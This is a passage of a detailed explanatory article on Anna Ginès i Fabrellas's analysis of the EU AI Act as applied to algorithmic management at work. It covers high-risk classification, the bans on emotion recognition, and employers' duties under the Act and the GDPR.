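# Anna Ginès i Fabrellas on the EU AI Act and AI at work

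## Who is Anna Ginès i Fabrellas, and what does the AI Act regulate at work?

Anna Ginès i Fabrellas is a labour-law scholar at Esade, the business and law school of Universitat Ramon Llull in Barcelona. She studies algorithmic management, the use of software to make or support decisions about workers, from hiring and shift allocation to pay, evaluation and dismissal. In 2024 the European Union adopted the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), its general law on artificial intelligence. Most AI used for algorithmic management is subject to the Act's heaviest requirements short of a ban. Ginès i Fabrellas has written about the Act for lawyers and companies, and has argued that algorithmic management needs its own rules.

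### From delivery apps to ordinary companies

Ginès i Fabrellas is an associate professor in Esade's law department and directs its Institute for Labor Studies. She studied law and economics at Pompeu Fabra University, where, according to Esade's profile page *Anna Ginès i Fabrellas*, she won a doctoral prize for her work on compensation for workplace accidents and occupational diseases. Her writing on algorithms still reflects that early work, and covers injuries and stress at least as much as privacy.

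Ginès i Fabrellas came to study algorithms through platform work, in which an app such as Uber or Glovo uses a formula to assign rides or deliveries. People who log on for more hours, accept more orders and work at busy times get better access to work, while people who turn orders down get less. She published a book on the subject, *El trabajo en plataformas digitales* (2021), and an article on working time without guaranteed hours, *El tiempo de trabajo en plataformas* (2021). Spanish lawyers had been arguing over whether platform workers were employees. Ginès i Fabrellas saw the formula as one reason to consider them employees, because a company that uses someone's past activity to decide what work they get next is directing them, as an employer does. Spain's Supreme Court took that view in September 2020. The "Rider Law" of 2021 then introduced a presumption that delivery workers on platforms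 are employees, and in an editorial that year Ginès i Fabrellas (2021) stressed that the law treats algorithmic direction as a sign of employment.

The same techniques then appeared in companies that had always had employees. In *Analítica de personas y discriminación algorítmica en procesos de selección y contratación* (2024), she compares Uber and Amazon. Uber automatically removed people from its platform if their rating fell below 4.5. According to 2019 press reports she cites, Amazon measured how many boxes its warehouse workers packed and how fast, and its software warned or even dismissed those who fell below a threshold.

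From January 2019 to December 2022 she led LABORAlgorithm, a project funded by the Spanish science ministry on how the law should treat profiling and automated decisions at work. Esade's *LABORAlgorithm* page lists ten researchers, mostly lawyers but including a data scientist. It also lists a video on the "proposals and dangers" of the draft AI Act. In 2023 she edited a collective book on algorithms and the employment relationship. Her 2024 article is part of a newer project, DigitalWORK, which is also publicly funded and studies the "fair, equitable and transparent" digitalisation of work.

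### Her two main texts on the Act

The 2024 article appeared in *Labos*, a Spanish labour-law journal, in a special issue on European AI rules. Ginès i Fabrellas last checked its web links on 6 October 2024, about two months after the Act entered into force. She wrote it for other lawyers and footnoted nearly every claim. Its main subject is people analytics, which means profiling candidates or workers from data to predict how they will perform. The article covers the Act as one of several relevant laws.

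Her other text, Esade's *Decalogue for applying the Artificial Intelligence Regulation in the workplace*, takes employers through ten points, from working out whether a piece of software counts as AI to training the people who run it. The English web version has no date and names no author, but it gives a job title, "Associate Professor, Department of Law; Director of the Institute for Labor Studies", that matches hers exactly. This is the main reason for treating the guide as hers. The guide is part of a report by Esade and the job site InfoJobs on the Spanish labour market in 2024. Esade's announcement of that report, *Longer hiring periods ease the seasonality of the Spanish labor market*, refers to 2024 as "last year", which puts publication in 2025. The guide is short and has no footnotes, so it is more useful for learning what she tells companies to do than for understanding her reasons.

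She contributed "The Algorithmic Management of Work: The Need for Specific Regulations" (title translated) to the next edition, according to Esade's news item on the *State of the Spain's job market in 2025* report.

Neither text establishes what share of workers are managed by an algorithm, and the figures they do give measure different things. The *Labos* article cites a global survey by the consultancy Mercer in which the use of people analytics rose from 10% in 2016 to 39% in 2020. Esade's guide reports that 8% of EU companies used AI of any kind in 2024, and 9.2% in Spain, against an EU target of 75% by 2030.

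### Four rights at risk

Ginès i Fabrellas lists several reasons for employers to buy these systems, including faster decisions, lower costs, and the promise of judgments based on merit where a human recruiter might be unconsciously biased. She does not accept that last promise. In the *Labos* article, she names four fundamental rights that algorithmic management threatens, and she is not surprised that the EU classes such systems as high-risk given those threats.

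The first concern is privacy, because these systems need a great deal of data and can infer things that nobody disclosed. Citing a 2013 study by Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel, Ginès i Fabrellas notes that a person's social media activity can be enough to predict their sexual orientation, political opinions, intelligence or use of addictive substances. Staying off social media is no protection, since a model can make predictions about one person from data on similar people. The study shows that such predictions are possible, not that employers make them. But she also describes a company, Deep-Sense, that offered to scan candidates' social networks and predict their personality and fit.

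Data protection is a separate right in EU law, with detailed rules in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A company may process only the data it needs for its purpose, and may not later reuse it for an incompatible one. Ginès i Fabrellas writes that training an AI system on very large datasets "seems" incompatible with these principles. Anonymising the data does not always help. For example, she notes that an anonymous dataset can identify people once someone combines it with another. She is right to hedge with "seems", because how much data a company needs depends on how it defines the purpose, and a regulator would have to argue that case by case. She adds that companies may fail to tell people that software is making decisions about them.

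Her view of AI's effect on health and safety is more mixed. She thinks AI could help greatly in preventing accidents, for instance through sensors that detect danger or analysis of accident records. But using it to measure productivity can speed up the work, which can lead to more injuries and stress. A system that assigns tasks or sets pay needs continuous data on how people perform, so it monitors workers even if the employer does not intend surveillance. Workers who cannot tell how the algorithm works may also fear for their jobs or not know how to behave to get a good score.

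Her example here is Amazon, where she says injury rates are clearly higher than at other companies in the sector, especially around Black Friday and Cyber Monday. She relies on press reports, one about warehouses with robots and another about compulsory 60-hour weeks in the holiday season. These don't fully support her claim, because neither separates the effect of automated decisions from that of long hours or fast machinery. She also mentions a 2021 California law that bans warehouse quotas incompatible with meal, rest and toilet breaks, which shows that legislators there took the pace of work seriously, whatever its cause.

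She devotes the rest of the article to the right to equality. She claims that AI systems reproduce the inequalities of the society that supplies their data, and then systematise and magnify them. Her account of CV screening shows how this can happen. An employer gives the software the CVs of the people it considers its best performers. The software finds what they have in common, such as a particular university, and looks for it in new applicants. If that university mostly admitted people from one social group, the software will favour that group even though nobody programmed it to. Lawyers call the result algorithmic discrimination when it puts people at an unjustified disadvantage on a protected ground such as sex or race.

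### How the Act works, and whom it addresses

The Act applies only to systems that meet the legal definition of an AI system. In Esade's guide, Ginès i Fabrellas reduces that definition to three elements: the system is machine-based, has some autonomy, and infers from the data it receives how to produce an output, such as a prediction, recommendation or decision.

The Act's requirements depend on the level of risk. The Act bans uses that pose an "unacceptable" risk. High-risk systems are legal if they meet requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. Limited-risk systems are mainly subject to transparency duties. Other accounts add a fourth tier of minimal risk, which the Act largely leaves unregulated. Most AI for hiring or managing workers is high-risk because employment is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, Annex III. The European Commission gives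 CV-sorting software as an example.

The duties also depend on whether someone is a provider or a deployer. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority in a professional activity. If a supermarket chain buys a program that ranks job applicants, the software firm is the provider and the supermarket is the deployer. The provider has to build the system so that people can understand and supervise it, and the deployer has to use and supervise it properly. A supermarket that writes its own program is both, and Ginès i Fabrellas warns companies in this position that they must meet both sets of duties.

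This scheme includes no "employer" or "worker" because the Act is a product-safety law, as the labour-law professor Iván Antonio Rodríguez Cardo explains in *El Reglamento europeo de inteligencia artificial* (April 2025). Every EU law needs a legal basis in the treaties. The Act is based on Articles 16 and 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which cover personal data and the internal market, and not on Article 153, the usual basis for labour law. An annex to the Act lists related legislation on lifts, pressure equipment, medical devices and vehicles. Such laws exist to let a product onto the market once it is safe enough.

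Employers come under the Act as deployers, and workers appear, at most, as "affected persons". Even "transparency" has a different meaning in the Act. As Rodríguez Cardo points out, Article 13 requires providers to be transparent to deployers, so that deployers can interpret a system's output and use it correctly. In her guide, Ginès i Fabrellas warns companies that meeting the Act's requirements does not make a system lawful, because data-protection, equality and workplace-safety law still apply.

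### The timetable in December 2026

The Act applies in stages, and the dates have changed since she wrote. The table follows the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and adds the position of employers.

| Date | What starts to apply | Position of employers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First prohibitions; AI literacy | Binding now |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules of Article 50; enforcement of the prohibitions, transparency and literacy rules | Binding now, for those who use the systems concerned |
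| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material | Binding now, but not specific to work |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III, including employment | Not yet binding |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | Not yet binding, and rarely about managing staff |

The high-risk rules were due to apply to employment systems from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days before that date and postponed their application to these systems by sixteen months. The legislators justified the delay by saying that technical standards were late, that member states had been slow to set up their supervisory authorities, and that applying the rules without either would have raised costs too much. Rodríguez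 Cardo had suggested in 2025 that parts of the Act might change before they took effect.

The schedule in Ginès i Fabrellas's guide, "from February 2025 to August 2027", was correct when she wrote it but is now out of date, because the high-risk rules for employment start four months after it ends.

Article 111(2) is less visible than the new date but may matter as much. As amended by the European Parliament and Council, it applies the high-risk rules to a system already on the market before they start only if the system's design later changes significantly. The relevant date is when the first unit of that type and model went on sale. A hiring program that reached the market in 2026 could therefore be supplied to new customers in 2028 without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as its design stays the same. Old systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.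 It is hard to predict how many private employers will benefit, because software changes often and whether an update counts as a "significant" redesign will be open to dispute.

For now, employers in the EU must respect the Act's prohibitions, which include most uses of AI to infer workers' emotions, and its transparency rules where they apply. They also have a duty on AI literacy, which has been weakened. The Act used to require companies to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and Ginès i Fabrellas's guide reflects that wording. The Commission had proposed replacing the duty with encouragement from governments, as Wolters Kluwer's *Everywhere at Once* describes. The final text keeps the duty, but companies need only "take measures to support" literacy and do not have to guarantee any particular level. The Act's duties on deployers of high-risk systems, including human oversight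 and telling workers before introducing a system, do not apply until December 2027. Employers that profile applicants today must already comply with the GDPR.

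## Which workplace systems does she treat as high-risk, and which as banned?

Ginès i Fabrellas treats most AI that hires, directs or evaluates people as high-risk. She also says the Act bans using AI to infer workers' emotions or to deduce sensitive traits such as race or trade union membership. Both statements are sound as summaries, but she does not mention an exception that takes some hiring software out of the high-risk category, and she describes the ban on deducing sensitive traits as broader than it is.

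### Employment on the high-risk list

Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or because its purpose appears in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas. Point 4 of the list covers employment. Part (a) covers systems intended for recruitment or selection, including those that target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. Part (b) covers systems intended for decisions about the terms of a working relationship, promotion or termination. It also covers systems that allocate tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits, or that monitor and evaluate their performance.

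The hiring software that Ginès i Fabrellas describes in her *Labos* article clearly falls under part (a). It includes programs that analyse video interviews, screen CVs, scan social networks or have candidates play games. In a game by the company Pymetrics, money accumulates as a balloon inflates, and the player has to collect it before the balloon bursts. Orange and yellow balloons burst sooner than blue ones. The game is supposed to predict how fast a candidate learns and how averse they are to risk. It falls under part (a) because its purpose is to evaluate candidates, regardless of how well it predicts these traits. Amazon's tracking of packing speed would fall under part (b).

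In Esade's guide, she says these systems are classified this way because they can significantly affect people's career prospects, livelihoods and rights. She cites "Article 57", but the passage is in recital 57. Recitals are the explanations at the start of an EU law, which help courts interpret it but do not create duties. In the article, she relies more on the threats to fundamental rights, and quotes a 2017 resolution in which the European Parliament warned of similar threats from automated processing of big data.

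The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, add that job candidates need protection because recruiters have more power and know more about the job and the market. The Commission also reads the employment category broadly, to include freelancers, platform workers and the self-employed, according to *Employment Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. Software that manages delivery riders can therefore be high-risk whether or not the riders are employees. Another law firm, Faegre Drinker (2026), warns that the Commission presumes even shift-scheduling algorithms to be high-risk.

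### Use, not technology

Ginès i Fabrellas tells companies that the risk level depends on how they use a technology, not on the technology itself. A chatbot is normally low-risk, but becomes high-risk if it plays a part in recruitment decisions. AI that automates production or checks product quality is generally not high-risk, unless the company also uses it to monitor or evaluate staff. By that reasoning, cameras that count defects on an assembly line become part of a high-risk system if the software starts attributing each defect to the worker on shift and a manager looks at the totals before an annual appraisal.

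In her article, Ginès i Fabrellas describes Mya, a chatbot that the job site StepStone bought. It talks to jobseekers, draws conclusions about their skills and interests, and suggests vacancies. The European Commission would probably say that Mya takes part in recruitment decisions even though it doesn't reject anyone, because the Commission's draft classifies systems that employment agencies use to suggest vacancies to jobseekers as high-risk. People also can't apply for jobs they never see, so companies should read her phrase "decision-making during recruitment" broadly.

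Her test also differs from the legal one, because she looks at how a company uses the system, while the Commission looks at its "intended purpose", as the provider defines it before the system goes on sale. The two tests give the same answer as long as the employer uses the software as its maker intended. But if an employer uses a tool sold for quality control to appraise people, Article 25 of the Act treats that employer as the provider of a high-risk system. Her test is therefore safer for employers to follow, because a company that relied only on the provider's description could take on a provider's duties without noticing.

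The Commission also says explicitly that a provider cannot make a system low-risk simply by requiring someone to review its output. A program that ranks applicants for a recruiter is still high-risk even if the recruiter is free to ignore the ranking.

### The exception she leaves out

Article 6(3) exempts some systems even though their purpose is on the list. The provider has to show that the system is intended for at least one of four things:

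- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories;
- improving the result of work that a human has already finished;
- detecting departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing the human assessment;
- a preparatory task, such as indexing files before someone assesses them.

The exception is meant for systems that do not materially influence the decision. It never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning one that uses personal data to evaluate things like their performance, reliability or behaviour.

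The European Commission illustrates the boundary with software that writes job descriptions. The software is exempt if it only turns the duties and required qualifications supplied by a recruiter into text, because that task is narrow. It is high-risk if it decides which qualifications the job requires, because it then influences who can get the job.

The provider makes this assessment, and must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can overrule the provider, and can penalise it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. Most employers buy their software, so they depend on the provider to decide whether the exception applies, and the provider has a commercial interest in selling a product with fewer legal requirements.

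In *Labour Rights and the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the labour-law researcher Zahra Yusifli traces how the exception got into the Act. It was not in the Commission's 2021 proposal. Some governments then complained that the high-risk list was too broad, and in 2023 the European Parliament proposed letting providers notify the authorities if they thought their system posed no significant risk. Human-rights groups objected that developers would decide for themselves whether the rules applied to them. The final wording, from January 2024, was a compromise.

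Yusifli's main objection is that employers rarely buy one system to do all their hiring. They use one tool to write the advertisement, another to find candidates, a third to match keywords in CVs, and perhaps a chatbot for the first interview. Each provider may claim the exception because its tool seems to perform only a narrow procedural task, but together the tools can determine who gets the job. She adds that developers could disguise profiling in the same way, for example by saying that a program only matches CVs against a list of skills when it also builds a profile of the candidate.

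Even so, Yusifli concludes that large-scale misclassification is unlikely, because a provider must meet several conditions at once and register the system publicly. The Commission's draft, which came later, addresses part of her objection. The Commission treats several AI systems as one if they work together and their joint output materially influences a decision about someone, so one component's exemption no longer counts. This should work well against a provider that splits its own product into modules. It is less clear how it would work when an employer combines tools from four unrelated companies, because the companies may not know what each other's software does.

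Ginès i Fabrellas does not discuss Article 6(3) in either text. She writes in the guide that workplace systems are "generally" high-risk, which leaves room for exceptions, but she doesn't explain what they are. This hardly matters for her article, since people analytics is profiling by definition and can't be exempt. It matters more for the guide, because a company that uses AI only to convert CVs into a standard format could read it and prepare for obligations it will probably never have.

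### The two bans

Article 5(1)(f) bans the sale and use of AI to infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that use biometric data to deduce a person's race, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. Biometric data comes from the technical processing of physical or behavioural characteristics, such as a person's face, voice, gait or way of typing.

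Ginès i Fabrellas lists both bans, but her description of the second omits the requirement of biometric data. A reader could wrongly conclude that the AI Act bans employers from predicting applicants' political opinions from their social media posts, one of the dangers she warns about. Article 5(1)(g) doesn't cover this because posts are not biometric data. Such a system would still be high-risk if an employer used it to select staff, and data-protection or equality law might well prohibit it. Yusifli notes that the ban also doesn't apply to labelling or filtering biometric datasets that a company acquired lawfully.

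In both texts, Ginès i Fabrellas correctly points out that the Act bans facial recognition systems at work only if they are intended to infer emotions or predict sensitive information. The Act allows an employer to install a gate that compares an employee's face with the photo on their pass, for example. The European Commission does not count this as high-risk, as long as the only purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. The GDPR still applies to the gate, and may be a bigger obstacle.

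### Where the Commission draws the line on emotions

The bans took effect in February 2025. Two days later, and four months after her article, the Commission published guidelines on how to interpret them. The guidelines are not binding, as Germany's Bundesnetzagentur notes on its page *Prohibited practices*. They make the ban on emotion inference wider than its wording suggests in some respects and narrower in others.

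The ban on emotion recognition covers physical and virtual workplaces and the whole employment relationship, from recruitment to dismissal, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. Ginès i Fabrellas had assumed that it applied to job interviews, although applicants do not yet work for the company, and the Commission agrees.

The guidelines also limit the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains. Article 5(1)(f) does not mention biometric data, but the Act's definition of emotion recognition does. The ban therefore covers software that infers an employee's anger from the rhythm of her typing, but not software that infers it from the content of her emails. The email software will usually be high-risk, however, if her employer uses it to monitor her.

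Pain and fatigue do not count as emotions, so a system that detects when a lorry driver is falling asleep is outside the ban. Software that detects a smile or a raised voice is also outside it, unless it infers what the person feels. Wolters Kluwer's commentary warns that developers could exploit this distinction by marketing a system as a smile detector when its real purpose is to measure enthusiasm.

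Commentators disagree about whether the ban on emotion recognition at work covers software that infers intentions, for example by watching employees' faces during video calls to predict who is about to resign. The Act's definition of emotion recognition includes both emotions and intentions, but Article 5(1)(f), which sets out the ban, mentions only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum therefore thinks the ban seems to leave intentions out, while Wolters Kluwer's commentary and the Dutch data protection authority think it includes them. The broader reading fits the purpose of the ban better, since an employer who can predict resignations from faces has just as much power over staff as one who can detect boredom. But the narrower reading is closer to the text, and the wording matters a great deal when a breach can lead to a fine.

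The medical and safety exceptions could have undone much of the ban. Yusifli, who does not discuss the Commission's guidelines, calls the exceptions a big loophole, because employers could collect data on workers' emotional states and claim a medical purpose. The Commission has since interpreted the exceptions narrowly, which will close most of this loophole if courts follow the guidelines. An employer can't rely on the exceptions for general monitoring of stress, burnout or depression, so an office wellness programme that tracks stress through a wristband would not qualify. A therapeutic system must be a certified medical device. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, but not protecting property or preventing fraud. A construction company might be able to use it to monitor a crane operator's attention if no less invasive method would work.

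Emotion recognition outside these limits is still regulated. A call centre, for example, may use AI to detect whether its customers are annoyed, but the system is high-risk under a different entry in Annex III, and the company must ensure it does not track the staff handling the calls.

### Did the risks of facial recognition motivate the bans?

Ginès i Fabrellas writes that the risks of facial recognition "without doubt" explain why such systems are on the banned list. As evidence, she cites a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, and reports that IBM's software had an error rate of 34.7% for Black women and 0.8% for white men.

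The study tested gender classification, in which software guesses from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. Recognising who a person is and inferring what they feel are different tasks. Large gaps on one task are a good reason to suspect gaps on others that use the same kind of images, but those would have to be measured separately. The study is closer to the second ban because it concerns software that sorts people by a trait, but sex is not among the traits listed in Article 5(1)(g).

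The legislators explained the ban on emotion-recognition systems in recital 44 of the Act. They doubted the systems' scientific basis and pointed to their limited reliability, lack of specificity and poor generalisation. People express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person does not always express an emotion the same way. The legislators also cited discriminatory outcomes, intrusion into people's rights and freedoms, and the imbalance of power at work.

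Discrimination is on that list, so her explanation is partly right. But it makes the ban look like a response to unequal error rates, which better training data might reduce. The legislators' other objections would remain even if a system were equally accurate for everyone. The ban also applies equally to faces, voices, posture and brain activity. In one of its precedents, the Hungarian data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank in 2022 to stop analysing emotions in recorded calls.

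Ginès i Fabrellas gives better evidence elsewhere in the article. She warns that interview software can wrongly treat a non-native speaker's errors, or cultural differences in expression, as signs of a poor professional profile. Among the works she cites for this is a 2019 review of the difficulties of inferring emotion from facial movements, which is directly relevant to recital 44.

Her account of HireVue, which sells software that assesses candidates in video interviews, is also more relevant than the 2018 study. The software used to analyse candidates' facial movements and tone of voice, but now analyses only their words. Ginès i Fabrellas believes no scientific evidence supported the earlier practice, although the company has not acknowledged this. She also questions the ethics of letting someone's voice determine whether they get a job. In a footnote she cites the journalist Hilke Schellmann,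 who found that interview software could give high marks to a candidate reading out a random Wikipedia entry in a language other than the one the software was using. After such an error, there is little reason to trust what the software infers from facial expressions.

### One interview, five versions

Small changes in function can move a system from one category to another. Suppose, for example, a company records its video interviews and buys software to process them.

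| What the software does | Classification | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribes the answers | Probably exempt | It changes the format and evaluates nothing |
| Marks passages as useful or less useful | High-risk | It makes a value judgement that can affect the assessment |
| Scores the answers and ranks the candidates | High-risk | It evaluates and profiles candidates |
| Infers a candidate's mood from the transcript and adds it to the score | High-risk | It evaluates candidates, but text is not biometric data |
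| Infers excitement or anxiety from the face or voice | Banned | It infers emotions from biometric data during recruitment |

The first classification is an inference from the European Commission's view that only converting the file format of job applications can be a preparatory task. It holds only if the transcription tool stands alone. If the transcript goes straight into a scoring module, the Commission would treat the tool and the module as one high-risk system. The third version's classification rests directly on an almost identical example in the draft, in which software scores applicants' written or oral answers to decide whom to invite to an interview. HireVue's current product, as Ginès i Fabrellas describes it, belongs here. Its earlier version would belong in the last row if it inferred emotions from faces and voices rather than only detecting expressions.

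The hardest case is a product sold for transcription that can also detect emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether the ban covers a system with emotion recognition as a secondary function. An employer who switches the feature off has a good argument that nobody is using AI to infer emotions, but that would be much harder to argue if the employer left it on and received a report on each candidate's mood with the transcript.

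## What must an employer do, on her reading?

Ginès i Fabrellas says that a company that knows a system is high-risk must tell workers before using it, put competent people in charge of it, manage its risks, protect personal data, check for bias and train staff. This is good advice for any employer, but Esade's guide is less reliable on who owes which duty. She tells "companies implementing high-risk AI systems" to run a risk-management system, and companies generally to check their data for bias, whereas the Act places both duties on providers. An employer that buys its software has lighter duties, most of them in Article 26.

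| What she tells companies to do | Legal basis | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Work out whether they are a provider, a deployer or both | Articles 3 and 25 | Both |
| Make the system transparent and supply instructions | Article 13 | Provider |
| Inform workers and their representatives before use | Article 26(7) | Deployers that are employers |
| Explain the system's role in decisions | Article 86 | Deployer |
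| Ensure human oversight | Article 14 (design) and Article 26(2) (staffing) | Provider and deployer respectively |
| Run a risk-management system | Article 9 | Provider |
| Assess the impact on personal data | Article 35 of the GDPR | Data controller, usually the employer |
| Check data for quality and bias | Article 10 | Provider |
| Train staff | Article 4 | Both, for any AI system |
| Ask whether the system is necessary and weigh its environmental impact | None in the Act | Nobody (her own recommendation) |

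### Provider, deployer or both

Ginès i Fabrellas does not mention that, under Article 25, an employer can become a provider without writing any software. This happens if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk, as when an employer uses a quality-control tool to appraise staff.

A change of purpose is the easiest of these to make by accident. An HR department might, for example, set up a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council specified the help that the original provider must give such an employer, including technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But the original provider doesn't have to give any of this help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into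 a high-risk one. The employer would then have a provider's duties without the documents it needs to meet them, so it should read the licence before it starts.

A provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, govern its data, register the system and check that it conforms to the Act. In *Navigating the impact of AI systems in the workplace*, a labour-law assessment of the Act, Cristofolini (2024) objects that providers of employment systems carry out the conformity check themselves, with no outside body involved. She thinks this relies too much on self-governance, given how little power and technical expertise workers have. The objection is stronger when the provider is also the employer, because the company then approves a tool for use on its own staff.

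According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), companies that build their own AI tools can now use simplified documentation if they have fewer than 750 employees and stay below a limit on turnover or assets.

### Notice before use, explanation afterwards

Article 13 requires the provider to supply clear instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, because an employer can only explain a system that it understands. Ginès i Fabrellas says in a single sentence that the employer must tell workers about the system beforehand and explain its role in decisions. The Act treats these as separate duties. The employer must notify every affected worker, but a worker has a right to an explanation only if several conditions are met.

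Before using a high-risk system, an employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives that they will be subject to it, under Article 26(7). The article doesn't specify what else the notice must contain. Cristofolini argues that the notice should help representatives interpret the system's output and understand how it influences the employer's decisions. She sees little use in details of how the developers trained the system, which most workers could not follow. Job applicants are not yet the employer's workers, but Article 26(11) separately requires deployers to inform people when a system listed in Annex III makes or assists decisions about them.

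The Act gives workers' representatives a right to information but not to consultation. Cristofolini recounts that the European Parliament wanted employers to consult them with the aim of reaching an agreement, but the final text mentions consultation only in a recital. Older EU laws may still require it. Directive 89/391 requires employers to consult workers or their representatives on how new technology will affect health and safety. Directive 2002/14 requires consultation on decisions likely to cause substantial changes in work organisation, in undertakings with at least 50 employees or establishments with at least 20. In *AI at Work*, a briefing for the digital-rights group CDT Europe, Lazaro Cabrera and Maier (2025) consider it unclear whether introducing AI counts as such a change under national laws.

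A worker is entitled to an explanation under Article 86 if three conditions hold:

- the employer took a decision about her on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III (systems for critical infrastructure are excluded);
- the decision has legal effects or affects her in a similarly significant way;
- she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

Suppose a warehouse worker misses a promotion after her manager looked at a performance score. She can ask what part the score played in the decision and what the decision's main elements were, even though a human made it. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier point out that this right adds to the GDPR, whose protection against automated decisions covers only those made solely by automated means.

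Lazaro Cabrera and Maier find it unclear whether employers have to offer the explanation unprompted. Article 86 grants a right "to obtain" one, which suggests that the worker has to ask. Workers may not know to ask unless the employer has given them the earlier notice about the system. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier also expect some explanations to be inaccurate, because most employers will struggle to understand the systems. A worker who receives no explanation can complain to the national market surveillance authority, but the authority has no duty to investigate or even reply. Article 86 also does not oblige the employer to change a bad decision.

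It is also unclear whether workers already have this right. The postponement to December 2027 covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 26. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponement also covers Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, so an employer could reply that its appraisal software is not yet legally high-risk. The employer probably has the better argument, because the right depends on that classification.

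Some workers may not receive a notice even after 2027. The Act exempts "operators" of older systems that nobody has significantly redesigned, and it defines operators to include deployers. An employer that keeps using an unchanged program from 2026 would therefore seem to owe its workers no notice under the Act, although other laws might require one.

### Human oversight

In her guide, Ginès i Fabrellas says that human oversight requires much more than a signature at the end of the process. The people responsible for it need the competence, training and authority to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to notice when it malfunctions. They must know that people tend to rely too much on automated results. They must also be able to interpret an output correctly, and to disregard it, intervene in the system's operation or decide not to use the system at all.

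Her list combines two articles. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that a person can do these things, and Article 26(2) requires the deployer to appoint suitable overseers and give them the necessary support. She leaves out the support, which may be the most expensive part for an employer, since a recruiter who is free to overrule a ranking still needs enough time to read the applications.

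Ginès i Fabrellas sees the challenge as making oversight effective "without undermining the automated nature of the process". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a supermarket chain receives 2,000 applications and its software recommends 50 of them. If a recruiter spends three minutes on every application, she needs 100 hours, and the software saves her little time. If she reads only the 50, she needs two and a half hours, but nobody reads the 1,950 applications the software rejected.

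Ginès i Fabrellas doesn't propose a solution, and the Act doesn't say how many decisions a person must check. Article 14 only requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The recruiter could spend another five hours reading a random sample of 100 rejected applications and record how often she disagrees with the software. This could reveal that the software regularly rejects good candidates, but it wouldn't help most of the candidates it had wrongly rejected. The employer would have to decide whether to rerun the whole selection.

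Cristofolini regards oversight as especially important in employment because the overseer will also be a worker, and she concludes that the overseer needs specific training. For the same reason, formal authority may not be enough. An employee who keeps overruling expensive software that her managers chose may worry about her next appraisal, so an employer that wants real oversight will have to make clear that overruling the software is part of her job.

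### Risk management

When Ginès i Fabrellas tells companies to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout a system's life, she is describing Article 9. Earlier in the guide she defines deployers as companies that implement high-risk systems, so an employer will naturally assume that this duty is its own. It is the provider's. The employer must do the following instead:

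- use the system in line with the provider's instructions (Article 26(1));
- monitor how it operates, and if there is reason to think it poses a risk, suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities (Article 26(5));
- keep the logs that the system generates automatically, where it controls them, normally for at least six months (Article 26(6)).

Providers' and employers' duties differ mainly in timing. A provider has to anticipate problems before the system goes on sale, while an employer has to react to those that appear in use. If a scheduling program starts assigning back-to-back night shifts, for example, the employer has to notice the problem, stop using the program if the risk is serious enough, and report it. The AI Act does not require the employer to have predicted the problem.

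Cristofolini points out that the duty to follow instructions gives providers a lot of influence. A software company that defines what a system is for and how to use it helps determine how another company organises its work. An employer that doesn't follow the instructions, for instance by using a safety tool to monitor performance, may be liable for misuse.

Some employers do have to assess risks in advance under Article 27, which Ginès i Fabrellas does not discuss. It requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services such as education or healthcare, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. A city council that screens applicants with AI would have to do one, but an ordinary retailer would not. Banks and insurers have to assess certain systems they use on customers, such as credit scoring, but not their hiring software. Cristofolini calls the exemption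 of most private employers inexplicable and the procedure, to some extent, a missed opportunity.

She also argues that employers must still consider workers' rights, because the Act leaves other legislation in place. Directive 89/391 requires employers to prevent risks to workers' health and safety, including risks from technology. An employer that followed her advice on risk management would therefore be doing much of what safety law already requires. But she is mistaken about which law creates the duty and how far it extends, since workplace-safety law does not cover every fundamental right.

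### Personal data

The data protection impact assessment in her guide comes from Article 35 of the GDPR. The duty falls on the company that decides why and how to process personal data, which at work is usually the employer. Cristofolini expects most AI used on workers to require an assessment. Under the guidelines she cites, one is necessary when the processing meets two criteria from a list that includes decisions with significant effects, systematic monitoring, data about vulnerable people such as employees, and new technology. Software that scores warehouse workers by their packing speed could meet all four.

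Article 26(9) of the AI Act will make the assessment easier by having employers use the information that providers must supply under Article 13. But the GDPR duty already applies, and Article 13 does not apply to employment systems until December 2027. Until then, an employer has to rely on what the software company agrees to tell it, and should settle what information it will get before signing the contract.

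### Data quality and bias

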